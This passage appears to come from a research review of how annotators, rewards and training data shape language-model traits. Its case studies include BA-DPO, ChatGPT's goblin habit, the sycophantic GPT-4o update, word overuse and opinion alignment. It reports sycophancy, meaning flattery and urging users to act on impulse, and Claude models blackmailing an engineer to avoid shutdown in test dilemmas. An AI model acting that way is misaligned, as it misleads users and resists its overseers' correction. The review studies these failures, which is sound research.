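Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, tried to remove workers' biases during tuning. BA-DPO stands for bias-adjusted direct preference optimization. Developers first name a feature f, such as length, and the method gives each worker k a number θ_k for how strongly they favor it. The probability that worker k picks answer y over y′ is

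P_k(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′) + θ_k[f(y) − f(y′)])

This is the choice model from the theory section with a separate β for each worker. Training adjusts the language model and the θs together. If a worker strongly prefers long answers, the model learns less when that worker picks the longer answer and more when they pick the shorter one.

Ferrara and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, one of the few public preference datasets that identify workers. It has 227 annotators, four of whom judged each pair of answers, and 30,847 choices after ties are dropped. They counted an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and annotators chose the long answer over the shorter one 73 percent of the time.

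The table shows the average length of the tuned models' answers. The "gap" is the model's accuracy at predicting raters' choices between answers of clearly different length, minus its accuracy on other pairs. A large positive gap suggests that the model relies on length.

| Training | Small model (0.5 billion parameters): tokens | Gap | Larger model (8 billion): tokens | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
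| Before preference tuning | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| Ordinary tuning | 385 | 12.6 points | 378 | 9.5 points |
| BA-DPO, one θ for all workers | 341 | 1.9 points | 344 | 3.4 points |
| BA-DPO, a shared average plus individual deviations | 335 | 0.1 points | 347 | 4.6 points |
| A fixed penalty on length | 311 | −4.0 points | 317 | −3.8 points |

BA-DPO removed about half of the added length. The fixed penalty removed more, but it left the models favoring shorter answers than the raters did. In an additional run, the small model with ordinary tuning predicted 64 percent of choices between answers of different length and 52 percent of the others. With BA-DPO, both figures were 52 or 53 percent. Most of what the model had learned about the raters' choices from ordinary tuning was therefore that they liked long answers.

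Knowing who made each choice did not help correct the models. A single θ for all 227 workers did about as well as the version with individual deviations. Ferrara and colleagues also tried separate θs with no shared average, but this removed only 17 percent of the added length, compared with 16 percent when they assigned the choices to random workers. This is because a chatbot's input doesn't indicate which worker's preferences to follow, so only the workers' average preference can affect its behavior.

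Identifiers do help describe the workers. In a simulation, the researchers signed chatbot answers with first names and had 60 artificial annotators favor names typical of women or of Black Americans to different degrees. The estimated biases correlated with the true ones at 0.95 and 0.98. One group of annotators disliked the names typical of Black Americans, and a single shared θ predicted that group's choices no better than chance. The test was favorable to the method because the artificial annotators followed the equation it assumes.

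The simulation also checks the theory of amplification. The annotators favored women's names by an average of 1.0 in log odds, and the KL penalty κ was 0.1, so at the theoretical optimum, tuning should multiply the odds of a woman's name by more than 10,000. Ordinary tuning of the small model raised the probability from 50 to 96 percent, multiplying the odds by about 27. This is still strong amplification, but training stopped after 1,000 steps, far short of the optimum.

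### Deciding what counts as bias

Worker identifiers don't remove the limit described in the theory section, that comparisons alone can't separate a shared bias from a sound preference. Ferrara and colleagues proved that workers' choices can determine the differences between their biases, as long as shared comparisons link the workers to each other, but not the average bias. For example, suppose that when two answers are otherwise equally good, one worker favors the longer by 1.2 in log odds and another favors it by 0.4. At least three readings fit their choices equally well:

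| Assumed value of length | First worker's bias | Second worker's bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 1.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

In the first reading, both workers overrate length. In the last, the first worker judges length correctly and the second underrates it. The readings lead to very different chatbots because, when κ is 0.1, every 0.1 that developers count as quality multiplies the odds of a long answer at the optimum by about 2.7.

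Someone therefore has to decide how much of the shared preference is legitimate, which Ferrara and colleagues call a normative decision. By default, their method keeps the feature about as common as it was before preference tuning, which treats the earlier model as neutral. Developers can also set a target. For the model that signed 96 percent of its answers with women's names, the researchers reduced the share to about 50 percent without any new ratings. They could also bring it close to 30 or 70 percent. An even split is a natural target for names, but there is no obvious target for length.

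Interpreting the gap in the table requires a similar judgment. If longer answers in MultiPref are often better because they explain more, a good model might predict choices between long and short answers especially well, so a gap of zero would not be the right goal.

Ferrara and colleagues suggest that judgments from people known to be unbiased could determine the average bias, but developers would first have to decide who those people are. They must also decide which features to correct for. When the researchers corrected only for gender in the simulation, they removed just 28 percent of the gender bias and almost none of the racial bias.

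### Worker identifiers and privacy

Most of these analyses need a record of who produced each label, and many public preference datasets don't include one. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) works around this for one such dataset, HelpSteer2, by treating each rating's position in the list of ratings as if it identified a worker. Scores differ between positions in how high and how varied they are, but the same position can hold ratings from different people, so this can't replace splitting the data by worker.

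Releasing identifiers can reveal workers' views on politics, religion or sex, because it links every choice to the person who made it. A method like BA-DPO also estimates each person's prejudices, and an employer could use these estimates to decide whom to hire again. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating both the identifiers and the estimates as personal data, and they used only datasets whose publishers had replaced names with codes.

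Codes offer less protection when workers write text. Geva and colleagues also trained BERT to recognize the five most productive workers in each dataset from their writing alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for each of them on CommonsenseQA, but below 0.5 on MultiNLI. Someone with other writing samples from a worker might be able to use them to identify that worker in a coded dataset. Developers can reduce this risk by splitting the data by worker themselves and publishing only the results.

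## Developers' own investigations of deployed chatbots

Outside researchers can rarely examine the ratings, rewards and training data behind a public chatbot, but the company that built it can. OpenAI has published accounts of how it traced two unwanted traits of ChatGPT, a habit of mentioning goblins and a sudden turn to flattery, back to training.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins with complaints in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Investigators checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 percent.

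A rise of 175 percent means 2.75 times as many mentions, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate. Nor can we identify a tic from frequency alone. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression that the context gives little reason to use, and a chatbot that helps people run fantasy games has good reason to mention goblins. The investigators later made this distinction when they counted raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons among the tics but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

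Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4. "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose, accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. But the concentration alone doesn't show that training was the cause. The Nerdy setting worked through a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation, and this one's call for "playful use of language" could have led to the mentions. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk about goblins more.

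### From the setting to the reward

To look for a cause in training, the investigators compared the model's outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets.

Comparing outputs within a task rules out the explanation that creatures came up more often in tasks with high scores. But OpenAI reports neither the number of datasets nor the size of the score differences. A figure of 76.2 percent requires at least 21 datasets, with 16 favoring the creature words. If the reward had no tendency to favor those words and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of the 21 would favor them about 1.3 percent of the time. The evidence would be stronger with more datasets,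 and weaker if the investigators searched through many reward signals and picked the most suspicious one.

Outputs that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the reward may have favored playfulness in general. This possibility makes little difference to explaining the habit, because Shapira and colleagues proved that tuning makes a behavior more common when it goes together with higher rewards, whatever the reason. However, their result concerns the total reward, and the audit figure covers only one part of it. The possibility matters more for repairing the model, because if the reward favors anything playful, another tic could replace the goblins once developers filter them out.

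### How the habit left the Nerdy setting

OpenAI applied this reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, but responses written without the prompt also mentioned creatures. The investigators therefore tracked these mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that they grew by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases. As an invented example, mentions might have risen from 1 to 5 percent of responses with the prompt and from 0.01 to 0.05 percent without it.

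The formula for ideal tuning in the theory section doesn't predict this. It treats each prompt separately, so a reward given under one prompt should leave the answers to all others unchanged. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learns under one can change its answers to others. This would explain the parallel growth, but so would some other reward that favored creatures under both conditions. Retraining the model without the Nerdy reward would distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

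Developers also reuse model outputs as training data, which can pass a habit on to the next model. OpenAI searched the example answers that GPT-5.5 had learned to imitate and found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It describes a feedback loop in which playful answers earn more reward, some of them mention creatures, the model starts to mention creatures more often, and developers then use its answers as training examples.

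GPT-5.5 fits this account, since it never launched with the Nerdy setting but still mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4. However, OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause, so the reward may also have affected it directly. The loop is plausible but unconfirmed without a count of the affected examples or a model trained on the same data without the creatures.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. Mentions of goblins in one version of GPT-5.4 then dropped, but they would have dropped even if training had played no part, because that personality had produced two thirds of them. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Because it made both changes, even a later model that never mentioned goblins would not show which one had worked. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to an instruction never to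 mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

### People or models behind the reward

OpenAI does not say who or what supplied the Nerdy reward. If people rated the answers, the cause might be the choice of annotators, or instructions that led them to equate nerdiness with whimsy. If a language model graded the answers, the wording of its grading prompt would matter in the same way as the instructions to annotators. A reward model trained on human ratings would combine both possibilities.

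What is known about OpenAI's practice doesn't settle the question. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, some of OpenAI's training bases rewards partly on scores from language models that read transcripts. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people also read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve the models. A rating attributed to a person may still come from a model, since some of OpenAI's trainers cheated by using AI, as Schwartz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*.

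The chatbot's habit of mentioning creatures was distinctive enough for investigators to trace it to one particular reward. But OpenAI's account does not explain why that reward favored creatures, so the role of data collection remains unknown.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an entire GPT-4o update because the model flattered users. The updated model also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began releasing the update in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see problems with the model's behavior, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

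OpenAI explained the problem twice. Its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The post said the company generally uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training but did not describe their role in this update. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison called the post "relatively thin" on his blog.

OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed the model's memory of past conversations and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought that user ratings, which can favor agreeable answers, had probably amplified the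 shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The common summary that thumbs-up ratings made ChatGPT sycophantic is therefore more definite than OpenAI's explanation.

Several changes could each pass a test and still fail together. In a hypothetical example, the old rewards give a flattering answer 0.15 less than a candid one, and each of three changes adds 0.06 in favor of flattery. Any one change leaves the difference at −0.09, and any two leave it at −0.03, so training still discourages flattery. All three bring it to +0.03, so training encourages it. With a KL penalty κ of 0.1, tuning would cut the odds of a flattering answer to about a fifth of their starting value under the old rewards, but raise them by about a third with all three changes. OpenAI has not published the data needed to replace these invented numbers with real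 ones.

Restoring the earlier version ended the episode, which is good evidence that something in the update caused it. To find out which change was responsible, OpenAI would have to train versions of the update that each leave out one change, and it doesn't report having done so.

### What the tests missed

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, had its own experts try the model, and gave a small group of users the new version in an A/B test. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, though they worried more about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

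The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on the same kind of evidence. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. If users tend to approve of flattery, training on their ratings pushes the model toward it, and the more flattering model then scores better in the test. Bansal and colleagues found a milder version of this problem, in which models scored better when the evaluation used the same feedback format as their training.

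Unlike the creature investigation, an A/B test includes a group of users who keep the old model, so OpenAI could have scored conversations from both groups for flattery afterwards. OpenAI says only that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show the problem in enough detail.

### Thumbs ratings as a mode of data collection

Thumbs ratings and paid rating tasks collect data in different ways, so they can differ in who responds and in how the same person responds.

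Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, which increasingly concern topics that hired annotators don't know. But users have no incentive to judge carefully. A company can monitor paid workers by including questions with known answers or repeating earlier items. It can't easily do this with users because they decide what to ask.

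Users also decide whether to rate at all. Suppose 10,000 people receive a flattering answer, and 1,000 love it while 9,000 mildly dislike it. If 10 percent of those who love it press thumbs-up and 0.5 percent of those who dislike it press thumbs-down, the company receives 100 positive ratings and 45 negative ones. About 69 percent of the ratings are then positive, although 90 percent of the people disliked the answer. This is nonresponse error, and having more users does not reduce it, so ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time would not have helped. OpenAI has not said what share of users press the buttons or how they differ from those who don't.

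The timing of a rating also affects what it measures. A user who asks whether to quit a job rates the answer within seconds, long before finding out whether the advice was good. The rating therefore measures how the user felt about the answer, but developers want to know whether it helped. Survey researchers would call this a problem of validity, and it would remain even if every user gave a rating. OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem when it said it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

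Cai and Li propose a way to filter out careless ratings from a related feature, in which ChatGPT shows a user two answers and asks which is better. They have two different models write the answers. If p is the probability that people in general prefer model A's answer, a user chooses it with probability

P(user picks A) = ½ + η(p − ½)

where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If A is the stronger model and p is 0.7 on average, an attentive user will pick A 70 percent of the time and a random clicker 50 percent. A user's record of choices therefore reveals something about their attention without anyone reading the conversations. The method needs outside information about p, because an attentive user facing p = 0.6 makes choices just like those of a user with η = 0.2 facing p = 1.

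This model of user behavior accounts for carelessness but not for a consistent preference for flattery. A user who always chooses the more flattering answer will look fully attentive if the stronger chatbot flatters more, but careless if the weaker one does, in which case the filter will drop their ratings. Filtering can therefore make the trained model more or less sycophantic, depending on which two chatbots the company compares.

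After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would revise how it collects feedback and weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It added sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to let behavior problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, and planned a trial phase for volunteers. Volunteers are also self-selected, so that phase would add detailed comments without making the sample more representative. The company also planned to offer several default personalities, the kind of feature that later produced the goblins.

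### How far trained traits spread

The goblin trait spread from one setting to the rest of ChatGPT. Anthropic's work on its Claude models suggests that the content of the training data strongly affects how far a trait spreads. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which a survey researcher would call a coverage error in the prompts. Nearly all of the training had consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, such as access to email, while the dilemmas required it to act through tools.

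To test this, the researchers added tool descriptions to some of the training prompts and made the accompanying instructions more varied. They did not change the users' requests, which the tools could not help answer. Behavior in the dilemmas improved faster than with the original prompts. The gain was small and may be partly due to the varied instructions, but the researchers measured it by directly comparing training runs, and neither of OpenAI's accounts includes such a comparison.

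They also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples, all written by AI models, and measured how often it then misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma.

| Additional training examples | Approximate size in tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The model faces a similar dilemma and does the right thing | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with more discussion of the ethics | 30 million | 3% |
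| A larger set with discussion of the ethics | 85 million | 1% |
| A user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice | 3 million | 1% |

Two sets of demonstrations can record the same choices and have very different effects. In both of the 30-million-token sets, the model does the right thing in every example. The sets differ mainly in how it explains itself, but misbehavior was five times as high with the plainer examples. In the advice examples, the quality of the writing mattered just as much. Misbehavior rose to 19 percent when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

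The advice examples also carried over better to other situations. Training on dilemmas that resembled the test improved test scores but not results on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can hide a problem without solving it. The model trained on advice did best on an older version of those audits.

However, the effects of training may not spread widely. Writing for another team at Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The effects may also depend on which model is trained. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce an OpenAI result in which rewarding traits such as truthfulness brought broad improvements. They succeeded with one open model but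 got much weaker results with others, possibly because their training data were not good enough for newer models or because those models had less room to improve.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because developers apply different standards to the traits they want and the ones they don't. One mention of a goblin in a thousand answers is enough to show that the habit has spread beyond the Nerdy setting, but training for honesty would count as a failure if it made only one more answer in a thousand honest. The creature habit also remained highly concentrated in the Nerdy setting, so it would probably count as narrow by the standard Anthropic applies to Claude's character.

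The contrast between unwanted habits and desired traits is partly due to which cases get noticed. An unwanted habit that stays within one setting draws few complaints, so companies tend to investigate the habits that spread. Desired traits get attention mainly in settings where they fail to appear.

### What a single case can establish

OpenAI's account of the goblins resembles a medical case report, which describes one patient in detail and can identify a cause convincingly when the doctors have the right test results. OpenAI could inspect individual rewards, compare outputs for the same task and search the training data, so its account links a trait in a deployed chatbot to a specific part of training more closely than any of the dataset studies do. But it doesn't include a comparison with a model that is identical except for the suspected cause.

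In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) compared pairs of training runs that had the same starting model and prompts but used judge models with different favorite animals. In each run, a small language model wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and the judge scored them. In 17 of 46 usable versions of the experiment, the trained model's preferences shifted detectably toward its own judge's animal, although it received only scores from the judge. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between the judges.

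The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7 percent. Both models in a pair also changed for reasons unrelated to the judge's favorite, and this shared change varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the effect of the favorite. Anyone who followed a single run from beginning to end could easily have mistaken the shared change for the judge's influence. The goblin effect was much larger and more visible, so OpenAI's explanation is less likely to be wrong in this way.

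Case reports also can't show how often a quirk in the rewards changes a chatbot, or how often investigators find the source. OpenAI's two published investigations both succeeded, and both followed public complaints. Willison found the existence of the first GPT-4o post more notable than its content. A company has less reason to write about a trait that nobody noticed, and little to write about one that it failed to trace. *The Goblins Are the Paperclips*, an online essay, treats the creature case as confirmation that narrow rewards affect unrelated behavior in the largest models. The case shows that this can happen, but the mixed results on Claude's character are a reason not to expect it every time.

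Independent review could make such reports more reliable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined OpenAI's investigation of a different training error and mostly agreed with its analysis. OpenAI's accounts of the goblins and of GPT-4o mention no outside review.

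## Outside measurements of released models

Outside researchers usually have only a model's answers, not the records that let OpenAI trace the goblins. They can measure a trait precisely, such as how often a chatbot uses a certain word or which group's survey answers it resembles. But several causes can produce the same trait, and the answers alone rarely show which one did.

### Why chatbots "delve"

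Between 2020 and 2024, the word "delves" became almost 70 times as common in the abstracts of medical papers. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million abstracts and listed 50 words whose use had risen sharply for no obvious reason. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new ones from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were significantly more common in ChatGPT's versions than in the originals.

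Chatbots' frequent use of "delves" does not seem to come from ordinary text. The word appeared 183 times per million words in ChatGPT's abstracts, but less than once per million on Wikipedia and in a collection made up mostly of news. The researchers could not check ChatGPT's training data.

In a follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared two versions of a small Llama model from Meta. The "Base" version had only learned to continue text, while "Instruct" also had fine-tuning and preference tuning. Both versions continued the same 9,853 half-finished abstracts. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in Base to 124.9 in Instruct. "Nuanced" had the largest relative increase, from 0.6 to 51.4, but 0.6 per million is about one use in the whole Base sample. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and used all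 but one of them more often than the human authors had.

This is good evidence that the overuse began after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to continue text. It doesn't show that preference tuning was the cause, because Instruct had also been trained on example answers.

To test whether raters reward the words that Instruct favored, the researchers made 30 pairs of abstracts. The abstracts in each pair were similar in content and length, but one contained many more of those words. They recruited 400 people from countries where English is widely used, 90 percent in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in such places. Excluding careless participants left 4,039 ratings. Participants preferred the version with more of the favored words 52.4 percent of the time.

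Juzek and Ward report this preference as highly significant, but their main test treats all the ratings as independent, even though each remaining participant gave about 19. Their second analysis allows for differences between participants, but it tests whether the preference is above zero when it should test whether it is above 50 percent. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the lead of 2.4 points is only 1.5 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

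Even if the preference is real, it may be too weak to explain the overuse. A win rate of 52.4 percent is a preference of about 0.1 in log odds. With a KL penalty κ of 0.1, tuning would multiply the odds of the favored style by about 2.6, but "underscore" became 29 times as common. When the richer version contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6 percent of the time.

### Is the raters' dialect to blame?

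A popular explanation for models' frequent use of "delve" is that it comes from the English of African contract workers. Willison (2024) summarized the journalist Alex Hern's argument that AI companies outsource rating to countries such as Nigeria, where formal writing has a slightly different vocabulary, and that the raters may have rewarded the words they use themselves. An essay that ayjay (2025) quotes in the blog post *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* instead attributes the habit to Nigerian text on the internet, which models learn from during pretraining.

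For Hern's explanation to hold, "delve" must be more common in the raters' English, these raters must prefer it more than other raters do, and tuning must pass that preference on to the model. The evidence for the first two steps is weak:

- **Use of the word.** Juzek and Ward checked their 21 words in a collection of texts from many English-speaking countries and found no variety of English in which the words were especially common. But most of the national samples contain only about a million words. "Delve" appears about once per million words on Wikipedia, so a country that used it three times as often might contribute only three examples.
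- **Preference for the word.** In an earlier experiment, 201 people in India showed no significant preference for or against abstracts with the overused words (p = 0.174). They tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, possibly because they already associated it with AI. The later experiment left out "delve" and the other best-known examples, so it can't test the claim about that word.

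Neither experiment included raters from countries such as the United States or Britain. If raters there have the same tastes, dialect is not needed to explain the habit. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters' youth could also matter, or that hurried raters treat certain words as a sign of quality. Showing the same pairs to raters in Nigeria, India and the United States would help separate these explanations. The dialect claim is a reasonable guess, but it has no direct support yet.

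### When the habits appear

Some developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training, which lets outsiders see when a behavior first appears. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the short answers of 105 models to 96 prompts and found that the models often made the same choices. It then tested several open models stage by stage. For the largest, a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, the share of answers that matched the most common choice rose from 23 to 54 percent when the model was trained to imitate example answers. Part of that rise came from the model learning to answer at all. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning added little.

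A model can also develop a habit that isn't common in its training examples. When asked to pick a word, the OLMo base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 answers. The fine-tuned model did choose it, although the word is rare in the data used after pretraining. Models from later training stages chose it less often. Searching the examples for an overused word may therefore miss the cause.

Open models are also imperfect stand-ins for commercial ones. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines the overuse of phrases that reject one idea to emphasize another ("not X, but Y"). It names human feedback as the probable main cause but acknowledges that this is an inference, because it did not compare models before and after tuning. *Not X, but When* (2026) measured a similar construction in Mandarin. Commercial models used it 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 for human writers.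 Ten of the twelve open models tested, including versions from several training stages, used it less than 0.5 times, so researchers can't use those ten to find the origin of the overuse.

### Whose opinions do tuned models resemble?

The best-known outside study of opinions is Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* Its models are now obsolete, but later studies still use its method. The researchers gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls. They compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the options with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For each question, the resemblance between a model and a group is

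resemblance = 1 − W/(N − 1)

where N is the number of options and W is how many positions, on average, the answers would have to move for the two distributions to match. Suppose a group splits evenly between the first two of four options and the model always picks the first. Then W is 0.5 and the resemblance is 1 − 0.5/3 = 0.83. The overall score is the average across questions.

The table compares an OpenAI base model with a later model tuned on human feedback.

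| Group | Base model (davinci) | Tuned model (text-davinci-003) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

After tuning, the group that the model resembled most changed from moderates to liberals, with similar shifts toward people with high incomes and more education. But the tuned model resembled every group, including liberals, less than the base model did, which is left out when people summarize the result, as they often do, by saying that tuning made the models liberal. The tuned model usually put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option, whereas people in any group disagree with each other. The theory of tuning predicts this kind of sharpening when the KL penalty is small.

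Santurkar and colleagues noted that the shift fits the published description of InstructGPT's workers, who were mostly young and well educated. They also warned that their method does not reveal the views of OpenAI's raters, because OpenAI had not disclosed who rated the answers for its commercial models. The match is also loose, because the description comes from only 19 survey responses and does not cover political views. AI21's tuned model still resembled the base models, so tuning does not always produce this shift.

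### Whose opinions do reward models favor?

Reward models are one step closer to the raters than finished chatbots. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) applied a similar method to seven open reward models. Each model scored every possible answer to a poll question, and Elle converted the scores into probabilities.

How closely reward models matched people overall depended mainly on which model was tested. In one dataset, the resemblance to all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. The models were more consistent in the order in which they favored different groups, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They best matched people from the American South with less formal education, while OpenAI's tuned chatbots in the 2023 study had best matched well-educated, high-income people. The two studies tested different models, and their results show that learning from ratings does not always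 favor the same groups.

The method may account for part of the ranking. Reward scores have no fixed scale, so a reward model whose scores differ only slightly will give every option nearly the same probability. It will then resemble the most evenly divided groups, even if it has learned nothing about their opinions. Comparing the results with those of a model that always gives equal probabilities would show how large this effect is.

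Other audits have found that reward models treat groups differently. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found biases against African American Language, and *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to reduce disparities between user groups. Such audits can identify a problem without showing whether the raters caused it.

### Newer models and the limits of questionnaires

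Models' answers to survey questions, like people's, depend on how one asks. The size of the effect varies with the model, the question and the change in wording, but even a small effect could matter. The tuned OpenAI model resembled liberals more than conservatives by 0.038. On four-option questions, moving about 11 percent of its answers by one position could produce a gap of that size. A model that tends to pick the first option will seem to hold an opinion if that option is usually "a great deal".

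Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with shuffled options and different prompt formats, and their conclusions held. Answer order is therefore unlikely to explain the overall pattern, though individual answers may still have changed. Elle added descriptions of a person, such as "I was born as a female", to the questions in three formats. The descriptions had statistically significant but small effects (effect sizes from 0.06 to 0.15) on how well reward models matched the described groups.

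Changing the task can affect a model's answers more than changing the wording. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned statements from personality questionnaires into 2,262 situations in which a user asks for advice. They compared the advice of 25 models with the choices of ten people per situation. The models' self-reported values were a poor guide to their advice. For example, models whose self-reports favored thinking before acting often recommended the impulsive option.

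The models also gave much more uniform advice than people did. When people split about evenly between two actions, a model's repeated answers agreed more than 91 percent of the time on average. Ten models from different families agreed with each other at least 83 percent of the time. The researchers had told the models to commit to one action, so these figures don't measure how often the models would take a side unprompted. The developers probably didn't all hire the same annotators, so a shared annotator pool is unlikely to explain the agreement between models. Similar pretraining text, similar guidelines, or training on other models' answers could each explain it.

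### Rival explanations

Each rival explanation predicts something that an effect of the annotator pool does not.

| Possible source of a trait | Observation that would separate it from an annotator-pool effect |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The base model already shows the trait, before anyone has rated its answers |
| Values inherited by the reward model | Reward models trained on the same ratings differ when they start from different base models |
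| Written guidelines | Different pools produce the same trait under the same guidelines, and it changes when only the guidelines change |
| AI-generated answers or feedback | The trait changes when developers replace the AI model that supplies them but keep the same human raters |

**Inherited values** have the clearest experimental support. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on the same ratings with the same settings. The reward models then scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The Llama versions gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions to words about love and relationships. The difference shrank during training but took roughly 100,000 comparisons to even out. Reward models built from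 a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. The effect on longer answers is less certain.

The researchers also ran the formula for ideal tuning in reverse. If π₀ is one model and π another, the reward that would turn the first into the second is

r(x, y) = κ log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt

Researchers can calculate the reward that would turn one model into another for any two models, even if nobody tuned one into the other. With more weight given to likely words, the reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a Llama model scored "Freedom" highest and "Love" near the bottom. The broader contrast between words like "Freedom" and words like "Love" also appeared in the pretrained versions, before any preference tuning. An outsider could therefore describe the difference between two models as a human preference, even though no rater expressed it.

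Fine-tuning on AI-generated answers can set a model's opinions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that Llama and Qwen models took on 550 questions about topics such as immigration. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, another set of AI-written answers, left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 15 points. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72 percent in WildChat were neutral and 67 percent in Alpaca were supportive.

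Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference tuning on standard datasets changes these positions little, but some of their results are less clear-cut. On climate change, tuning on a dataset with AI-generated ratings raised support by 20 points with one method and 27 with another, more than Alpaca's effect on immigration. The annotator pool could still matter even if fine-tuning has a strong effect, because at some companies the same workers write example answers and rate them.

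**Written guidelines** are harder to study from outside because a developer may apply them through raters, example answers and AI graders at once. Kutasov and colleagues showed with Claude that rewriting examples to fit a company's guidelines can greatly change behavior. But a guideline may have little effect on questions in a different format. Santurkar and colleagues found that tuned models declined as few as 1 to 2 percent of the multiple-choice questions they were given, although developers had encouraged such models to avoid taking sides on contentious issues.

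### Why resemblance does not establish the cause

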